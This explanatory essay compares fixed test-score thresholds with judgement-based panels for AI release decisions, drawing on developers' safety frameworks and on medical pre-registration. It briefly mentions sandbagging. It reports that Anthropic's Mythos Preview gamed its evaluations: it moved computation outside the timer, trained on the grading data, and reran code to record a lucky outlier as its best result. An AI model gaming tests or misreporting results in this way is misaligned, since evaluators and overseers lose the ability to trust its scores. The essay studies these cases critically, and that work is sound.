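# Fixed Thresholds and Judged Panels in High-Stakes Release Decisions

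## The two ways of deciding, and the choices inside them

A release decision is an AI developer's choice to release a finished model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. The people deciding have test results and perhaps reports from staff and outside experts. They can commit beforehand to a cut-off on a single measure and follow it, or they can consider everything they know about the model and make a judgment. Hospitals, central banks and employers face the same choice of method when they decide whom to treat, when to change interest rates and whom to hire.

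OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used both of the cautious outcomes in 2026. In September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, if suitably equipped, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended targets, without step-by-step human direction. It released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI kept a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, inside the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives that model as an example of one held back because there wasn't enough time to meet the company's safety standards.

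### Tests, system cards and safety frameworks

An indicator is any measurement or report that serves as evidence about the risk. For AI models, the most common indicators are capability tests, which are sets of tasks that show what a model can do, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing into automated evaluations, which every covered model undergoes before release, and slower "deep dives", which can include probing by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would, using a version that rarely refuses requests, at its highest settings, with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better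 ways to draw them out.

The public learns about these tests mainly from the system card, a document published with a model in which the developer gives its own account of its tests and findings. Some cards are long. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the card Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 ran to 123 pages. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk area and its reasoning for the decision, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance to protect trade secrets.

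The card is based on a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at different levels of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a key part of these policies as "if-then commitments", which specify a response if a model reaches a predefined level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

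The frameworks began as voluntary documents but now carry legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of both. It also kept using its older Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting as of August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

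The "level of ability" in most of these policies is a capability threshold, a described level of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk is typical. A model reaches it if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That description doesn't include a test score, so somebody has to decide which results would show that the help is meaningful. The formal finding that a model has or has not crossed the threshold is called a determination.

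Developers could instead set limits on estimated risk or computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the main options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A limit on estimated risk, stated as a probability of a given amount of harm, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators set such limits using historical data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have neither. Computing power is far easier to measure, and EU law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. However, compute is a poor proxy for danger because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between the two, though it lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

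### The fixed threshold and the judged panel

A fixed threshold is a single cut-off on a single indicator. Before anyone knows the result, the developer writes down a test, a cut-off *c* and the action it will take if the model's score *x* is at least *c*. Suppose a company writes in January that only vetted customers will get any model that solves at least 30 of 100 specified hacking tasks. If its new model solves 34 in June, the company restricts it to vetted customers. If the model solves 29, the rule imposes no restriction, even if the testers are uneasy.

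A judged panel is a set of indicators that named people weigh by judgement to reach one decision. "Panel" refers to the indicators, as in a panel of blood tests, not to the people. In the same June, the company's managers might have the 34 solved tasks, an outside reviewer's report, a survey of staff who had used the model for a month, and a log of its behaviour inside the company. They might conclude that the model is less dangerous than a score of 34 would normally indicate, because the tasks resembled published exercises. If the model had solved 29 tasks, they might still restrict it because of what they found in the log.

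*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages from one of Anthropic's earlier policies, in which the named people are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They receive a report on the model's capabilities and make the "ultimate determination" of whether the company has shown that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If they decide to proceed, they share the decision, the underlying report, and any internal and outside feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward.

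A capability threshold is usually a description, and people judge whether the evidence fits it, so it is not a fixed threshold in the sense just given. A developer can therefore publish a document full of thresholds and still decide almost everything by judged panel. METR singled out xAI and Magic as the two companies whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concedes that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

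### Four choices that usually travel together

A developer that switches from one method to the other may change four things at once: how many indicators count, whether a rule or a person combines them, whether the criteria are set before or after the results, and whether the outcome is binding. Each can vary independently. The definition of a fixed threshold settles the first three. The definition of a judged panel settles less, since the panelists may or may not have written down their criteria beforehand, and their verdict may be final or advisory.

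Readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these choices for evidence about another. A study that gives the same ten indicators to a formula and to a group of experts compares two ways of combining indicators, but it cannot show whether one indicator would have worked as well as ten.

A mechanical rule turns indicators into a decision without judgement, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer, and it can use any number of indicators. One way to combine them is to compute a composite index, a single number built from several indicators by stated weights or a statistical model, and to set the cut-off on that number. A simpler way is to join the indicators with "or", as OpenAI did when it defined its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets that threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in a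 fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained over several months. Either condition suffices, so a weak result on one cannot offset a strong result on the other. Assessing the conditions may still require judgement, because although calendar time can be measured, somebody has to decide what counts as a "superhuman research scientist".

Google used the reverse combination, one indicator and a judge, in March 2025. The company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had improved so much on tests of cyberattack skill that it had passed an "early warning alert threshold". Google had set this threshold itself, but it still had to judge what passing it meant. It did not treat the alert as proof that the model had reached the critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. In the passage that Newman and colleagues quote, the company said that revisions over the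 next few months might reach that level and that it had accelerated its work on mitigations.

Developers also choose when to set their criteria. A pre-registered criterion is one that the developer has recorded and dated before seeing the result, so that outsiders can detect later changes. It need not be a number; managers could pre-register the questions they will ask and the kinds of answer that would lead them to hold a model back. A number fixed in advance can also change later. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google sets alert thresholds before its assessments, and these may already draw on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches one, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level. If it finds the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold. The update could correct a threshold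 that was too cautious, or it could be a convenient way to dismiss a valid warning. A dated record is useful because it shows that the threshold changed, but it does not show which of these explanations is right.

The remaining choice is whether a consequence is binding, meaning that the decision-makers must carry it out once the condition holds, or advisory, meaning that they may decline to. Fixed numbers can be advisory, as they are in OpenAI's framework. Its automated tests come with "indicative thresholds", scores that the company has determined in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Nobody has to restrict a model because it reaches one of these scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which considers them with all the other evidence and makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment". The group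 can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

Once a model is judged to have High capability, the framework bars OpenAI from deploying it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the company must have safeguards in place even during development. Deciding whether particular safeguards are sufficient also requires judgement. The group only makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

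The distinction also determines what counts as an override, which is a decision by people to depart from the result of a mechanical rule. If the rule was only advisory, people who go against it have not formally overridden it, and they may leave no trace of their disagreement.

### Four standards of comparison

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right. The two possible errors are releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one. They rarely do equal harm, so a method that makes fewer errors can still be worse if its errors are the more harmful kind.

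A decision method resists gaming when it is hard to change the decision without changing the risk. An engineer might game it by training the model towards a particular test, or an executive might choose a friendly reviewer. The model can also distort the result. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, as an area for research.

A decision is explainable if the people responsible can state the reasons for it in a form that others understand. It is auditable if an outsider can check that it followed from the evidence and the rule. A decision can be either one without the other, even though clear reasons seem easier to check than muddled ones.

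A decision rule can be easy to explain but hard to check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on the proposal, OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and a lower value means better prediction. A decision based on it would be easy to explain, because the extra safeguards would apply whenever a model predicts text better than the agreed limit allows. OpenAI has published the figures for its own models over time, but InfoCom, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that they come from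 the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. An outsider could therefore follow the reasoning but would have to take the number on trust. By contrast, anyone could recompute the result of a formula with forty published weights, fitted by a statistical program to public data, but perhaps nobody could explain why one indicator counts for twice as much as another.

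## Fixed thresholds set in advance

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold is fixed if any two people who apply it to the same model must reach the same decision. To set one, a developer has to settle five things before testing starts: the quantity it wants to limit, the test and how to score it, the cut-off, who does the measuring, and what happens if the model reaches the cut-off. If the developer leaves any of these open, someone has to decide it after the result is known.

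xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came close in August 2025. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before the company would deploy it. The cut-off and the consequence are clear. However, the questions belong to an internal test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the published criterion doesn't explain how to grade an answer that gives away only part of what the user wants. An outsider who wanted to check the figure would have to start by asking xAI for the test.

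Specifying the test procedure usually takes the most writing. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems that do research, has evaluators register the task, the model, its tools, its budget, the baseline for comparison, the rules for a valid result, when to stop and how to analyse the data. Any of these can affect a score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cyber threshold that all developers could share. A model crosses it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, even once, within a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without a set budget, a developer could keep its model below the threshold by stopping each attempt early.

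Scoring needs the same care. Models sometimes refuse to answer, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can exclude refusals, ask again or count them as a separate category, with substantially different results. In a test for dangerous skills, counting every refusal as a failure would make a capable but reluctant model look harmless. Scoring code can also contain errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a bug that produced a false gap of 48 percentage points in factual recall scores, which the researchers found by comparing the raw answers with the scores. A rule against changing results would have preserved the mistake, so the written procedure needs a way to correct errors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state beforehand which departures from the plan they will allow.

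The plan also needs a date that the developer can't alter. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) relied on the time its plan was pushed to a public code repository, because people can forge the dates on their own edits.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar models but different commitments about how to respond to a worrying result. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk after evaluations in which it completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The company then introduced safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no particular response. Anterola and colleagues regard OpenAI's case as a functioning threshold. That is a little generous, because the High level is a description and people at OpenAI judge whether a model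 fits it, but OpenAI had at least committed to a response.

Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but the April 2026 version of its policy no longer names the tests that would show a model has crossed them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote of the lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

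In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, a limit on risk came closest to what people care about, and a limit on computing power was the easiest to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that limiting risk directly allows the same unit, such as expected deaths, to be used for both cyberattacks and epidemics, whereas a company that sets a separate capability threshold for each field may unknowingly accept far more danger in one than in another. Risk limits can be very precise, as in US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

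Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model very well, partly because developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A capability threshold doesn't require such an estimate, but it leaves out how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept. It should then build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and use them to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too great without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when it makes decisions. The risk estimates help set the threshold but don't determine it, because they are too uncertain to serve as a strict rule. Koessler and colleagues observe that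 companies have tended to ask whether an ability could possibly lead to a catastrophe and pay less attention to how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be.

Developers don't seem to have said much about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's framework at 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. Many developers also judge a model by the risk it adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose different baselines. If each company compares its model with those its rivals have released or are about to release, all of them can conclude that they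 are adding very little risk.

Anterola and colleagues tried to do the calculation for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They did this with and without AI and added up the differences. If AI raised attempts from 1,000 to 1,200 and the success rate from 10% to 15%, and each success cost $1 million, the annual harm would rise from $100 million to $180 million, and AI would account for $80 million of it.

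Using their own figures for the most advanced models, the researchers estimate that open public access adds about $68 billion of harm a year. Their reference point is $1 billion, taken from the definition of a catastrophe in California's law. Only keeping a model inside the company clearly brings the harm below that level. But most of the inputs are the researchers' assumptions, the baseline of $500 billion a year could be several times too high or too low, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. The only finding they state strongly is that the harm from public access exceeds the reference point. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to produce a number. The exercise supports the advice to use risk estimates as a guide to setting thresholds, but it also shows why a company shouldn't yet base the decision on such an estimate alone.

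Computing power has the opposite problem. Companies can count it, but its connection with danger changes with training methods. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, yet it did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A compute threshold set between the two would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed the stronger GPT-5. Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that refines it. New ways of teaching models to reason then made post-training so productive that developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the performance that previously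 took $200 million and $2 million.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so the old ordering might return. Even then, if a large model writes the training material for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as those above it, although many of the techniques stop helping after a point. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the legal thresholds it reviews, including the EU's, imposes any duty based on this later computation. It still treats training compute as a useful first screen, as do Koessler and colleagues. That screen can miss dangerous systems,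 however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on specialised data might have dangerous abilities in one field while doing poorly on general tests.

### Where to put the cut-off

Once a company has chosen what to measure, it has to pick a number, and the right number depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs *a*, that releasing an unsafe one costs *b*, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe. Releasing it then has an expected cost of *pb*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*. Holding back is cheaper when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to:

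*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If an unsafe release is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, the company should hold the model back whenever the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 1%. If the ratio is nine to one, the cut-off rises to 10%.

The answer therefore depends heavily on whose losses go into the formula. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay, through lost sales and lost ground to competitors, while the victims of an attack would bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. A company that counted only 9 of the 99 units of harm, because it expected to pay for no more than that, would release models ten times as likely to be unsafe as the public should accept. This is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits on risk. But regulators disagree about the acceptable likelihood of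 an accident that kills 1,000 people, with limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year.

A company should also set the costs *a* and *b* before it sees the result, since it could otherwise choose values that justify whatever it wanted to do. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) makes the same objection to tuning thresholds once the result is known.

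The formula limits the probability that a model is unsafe, but a test produces a score. To connect the two, the company needs to know how often safe and unsafe models get each score, and how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test. Suppose the company initially puts that chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. To get down to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, it needs a test result that is at least 11 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. In practice nobody has a large collection of models known to be safe or unsafe, so choosing a cut-off score always involves some judgement about what the score means.

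Scores are also noisy. On a test of 100 independent tasks with a cut-off of 50, a model with a true success rate of 45% will reach the cut-off about 18% of the time by luck. The company would then hold back a model that it meant to release. A model with a true success rate of 55% will score below 50 about 13% of the time, and the company would then release a model that it meant to hold back, which is the more dangerous error.

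If missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, the company should set its cut-off some way below the level of ability it fears. Suppose it fears a true success rate of 50% and is willing to miss a model at that level no more than 5% of the time. On a 100-task test, it then has to act on any score of 42 or above. This causes more false alarms, because a model with a true rate of 45% will now trigger the rule about three times in four. A longer test reduces this trade-off. With 1,000 tasks, a cut-off of 474 gives about the same protection, and the safety margin shrinks from eight percentage points to less than three. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If many of them depend on the same skill, a hundred tasks provide less information than a hundred independent ones would.

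Under the rule in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, an AI system has made a useful improvement only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its average gain (the range of values that fit the data) reaches the smallest gain worth having. Using the lower end rather than the average itself adds a margin that protects against false claims of success. A safety rule needs the opposite margin, so that the developer releases the model only if the upper end of the interval for its dangerous ability stays below the cut-off.

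Small tests need especially wide margins. With only ten attempts at the simulated network attack, a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing them all. It would then fall below the shared threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, which is a single completion. A margin for luck also doesn't correct a test that consistently draws out less than the model can do.

### What pre-registration changed in medicine

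Medical researchers have far more experience with setting criteria in advance. A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The researchers are supposed to name one of them beforehand as the primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment. If they chose afterwards, they could pick whichever measure turned out well.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had registered its outcomes publicly before publication, and all of the later ones had.

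A before-and-after comparison can't establish that registration exposed many false successes. Every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternatives. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later treatments weren't being tested against stronger alternatives. However, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

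Their list of trials suggests that the earlier and later trials also differed in how they judged success. Roughly half of the earlier ones used intermediate signs such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes, which are harder to prevent. This probably doesn't explain everything, because about half of the earlier trials that counted deaths or other serious events also found a benefit. Disappointing results are common in very large trials anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

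In 12 of the 25 later, registered trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, they could have claimed success in almost half of the trials, close to the 57% of the earlier period. Some of those 12 benefits may have been real. The comparison shows how much room there was for selection, but not how often earlier researchers used it.

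Registering outcomes in advance doesn't ensure that researchers report them correctly either. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each of the 67 published articles with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and accepted any change that the researchers had declared. Even so, 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

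The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter it received and replied that it used its judgement to decide which outcomes to report. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* also rejected every letter it received. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that their articles breached.

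Goldacre and colleagues did not examine motives. They also had no unregistered trials for comparison, so their figures can't show how much worse reporting would be without registration. The figures do show that outsiders can use a dated public record to find a change. Someone still has to check for changes, which took the team one to seven hours per trial, and someone with authority has to respond.

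The lesson applies only partly to AI. A trial has one planned analysis and a registry that an outside body runs, while a developer may test many versions of a model over a few months against criteria in its own documents. Trial researchers also usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer that wants to release a model hopes to find no dangerous ability. But a developer with enough tests to choose from could similarly emphasise the reassuring ones.

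### The argument for fixing the criterion

The argument for fixed thresholds rests on three claims: the people who decide about a release stand to gain from it, their interest will affect how they read the results if they have discretion, and a rule fixed in advance removes that discretion. If all three are true, a developer should commit to the rule before it has a result to interpret.

Developers gain from releasing models. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choices about GPT-5 partly to strong market pressure, including competition from Anthropic's coding models. Many of the experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that companies would really halt development after breaching a threshold, and they cited competition as the reason. Companies also have reasons to be cautious, since a disaster would damage the one responsible, and OpenAI did hold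 back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the argument requires only that the pressure mostly favor release, not that every decision-maker want every release.

Discretion plausibly lets this interest influence decisions, though the evidence from AI developers is thin. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. The medical trials show that researchers with reputations at stake often report something other than what they had planned, even when rules forbid it. Bias doesn't require dishonesty, since someone who hopes for a particular answer may look harder for faults in the tests that point the other way. But discretion is also useful, and the people who noticed the false 48-point gap were using theirs. There is therefore a risk of bias, but it remains unclear whether the bias does more harm than the flexibility does good.

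The claim that a fixed rule removes discretion is the weakest of the three. Someone has to choose the test and the cut-off, and the same interest that could bias the reading of a result can favour a test the model is likely to pass. For example, to guard against loss of control over its models, xAI's 2025 framework required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The cut-off was clear, but the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. The cut-off also allowed a model to lie in nearly half of the cases, and xAI reserved the right to revise its list of tests.

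Less obvious choices can have the same effect. A developer might try 15 ways of wording a test and register the one on which its model looks safest. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* accepts trying many wordings as part of designing an experiment, but it requires researchers to disclose how many they tried and on which models. Koessler and colleagues warn that when a rule uses a risk estimate, the company has a reason to produce a low one. They suggest having different people assess different steps of a scenario, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single person can control the overall estimate.

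Fixing a rule in advance moves much of the discretion to an earlier stage. This still helps if the people designing the test don't know how the model will score, because they can't easily aim for a particular result. The protection weakens as they learn more. A company that has tested a half-trained version of the model can roughly predict the finished model's score and set the cut-off just above it. The case for a fixed threshold is therefore strongest when the developer sets the criterion before training, outsiders help choose the test, and the record includes the trial runs. It also depends on the company following the rule.

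A rule can only be as good as its test. A company with a poor test might do better to treat the score as one piece of evidence among several, and xAI has moved in that direction. The section on accepting risk in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains no numerical limit. xAI promises safety margins without giving their size, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

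## How a judged panel reaches a decision

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April 2026, when it found that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic published much of the evidence in the model's *System Card* (2026), which lists the tests, surveys and examples behind the finding, and the company is fairly open about the weaknesses of each.

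The threshold is meant to detect a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. A model crosses it if it can either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, which roughly means compressing two years of progress into one. The acceleration has to come from AI, so it wouldn't count if Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring people or buying computers.

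Anthropic's specialists write up their results, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer reaches a finding without applying a formula to the evidence.

### How the research tests became saturated

Anthropic used to have something closer to a fixed threshold. It gave each model a set of research tasks as rule-out tests, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the abilities needed to accelerate research. The company matched the scores to hours of human work. In one task, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. A 4-fold speedup counts as one hour of human effort, a 200-fold speedup as eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup as forty hours.

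Mythos Preview made the code run 399 times as fast and passed the forty-hour mark on a forecasting task. It also sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 52, when any factor above 4 would have matched four to eight hours of human work. Among the tasks with published scores, it missed the highest mark only on building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. It passed 77% of the complex tests, below the forty-hour mark of 90%.

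Anthropic no longer counted the results of its rule-out tests towards its determination, because the tests had reached saturation. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a model can't do a researcher's job, but passing is only weak evidence that it can, since researchers do much more than solve well-defined problems. Saturation therefore left Anthropic without its clearest evidence that its models were below the threshold, but it didn't show that they were above it.

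The cut-offs were also less reliable than they looked. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, made the code 190 times as fast with the standard supporting software, which missed the eight-hour mark, and 427 times as fast with an experimental version, which cleared the forty-hour mark. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. It moved computation outside the part of a program that the timer covered, and it found and trained on the data used to grade a forecasting task. Anthropic excluded those runs, and people checked the best remaining scores by hand.

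The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6. Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic based that finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff and counted one missing answer as a no, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

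### What the staff reported

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents' complaints included poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing, trouble managing vague week-long tasks, and a failure to check its own work.

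Anthropic suspected that the numbers were too high. After the survey for the previous model, it had discussed the question with respondents and the numbers had gone down, but it didn't hold such discussions this time.

The question about entry-level staff works as a rule-out test. A model that can't replace a junior engineer can't replace the whole research staff, but one that can might still be far from replacing the senior people. The answers from the 17 people who didn't think the model could replace entry-level staff yet are therefore more informative than the one yes. Still, 18 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, one yes would be compatible with up to about 27% of the staff agreeing.

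Anthropic also published three examples of the model falling short. In the first, an employee asked it for a tutorial on adapting code to a different kind of chip and caught four factual errors, despite asking it twice to check the facts. In the second, a user asked whether Anthropic's interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user told it to try, which immediately settled the question. In the third, the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best.

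These cases are vivid and show weaknesses that a score of 399 doesn't reflect, but it is harder to say how much they prove. Anthropic looked for failures and found some, as it would have with human researchers, and it didn't report how often they happen. Claude found and summarised the cases, although people vetted them. The company's better argument is that several employees had worked full time on these problems for months without solving them, so more careful prompting probably wouldn't fix them.

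### A bend in the trend

Anthropic also looked at how quickly its models had been improving. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a composite index called the Anthropic ECI, which it adapted from a public index by Epoch AI. A statistical method called item response theory puts the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. The company then fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and divided the slopes:

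slope ratio = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 20, the ratio would be 2. The ratio depends on where the break falls, so Anthropic tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Anthropic had intended the measure as another way to rule out danger, since AI couldn't have accelerated progress if progress hadn't accelerated. Instead, Anthropic found an acceleration and had to explain it. The result was uncomfortable because the threshold concerns a doubling of progress.

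The measurement was rough because the lines ran through only a few models and few benchmarks were hard enough to locate Mythos Preview precisely. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered its score. Data remained thin for later models. The trade publication R&D World noted that Anthropic calculated the score of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, from only 11 benchmarks. Anthropic still accepted that the bend probably reflected a real speedup in its progress, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI wasn't responsible.

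The most direct reason was that Anthropic could trace the gains it had identified to particular advances by human researchers. The researchers confirmed in interviews that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Outside reviewers received more detail, but everyone else has to trust the company.

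Anthropic also investigated several claims from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. These cases are useful evidence of how easily enthusiasm can inflate a first report. The company acknowledges a selection bias, because it concentrated on positive claims and would have been less likely to find a contribution that nobody had noticed.

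Anthropic's argument about timing is weaker. The company reasons that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of building it, which people did with earlier models, so even if AI had caused the acceleration, Mythos Preview would not be the model responsible. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, replies that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one. Anthropic's reasoning would also mean that the index can never count against the model under assessment, only against the models before it.

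### From productivity to progress

The remaining reason starts with a second survey. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. (A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very large answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 2 and 8, it is 4 rather than 5.)

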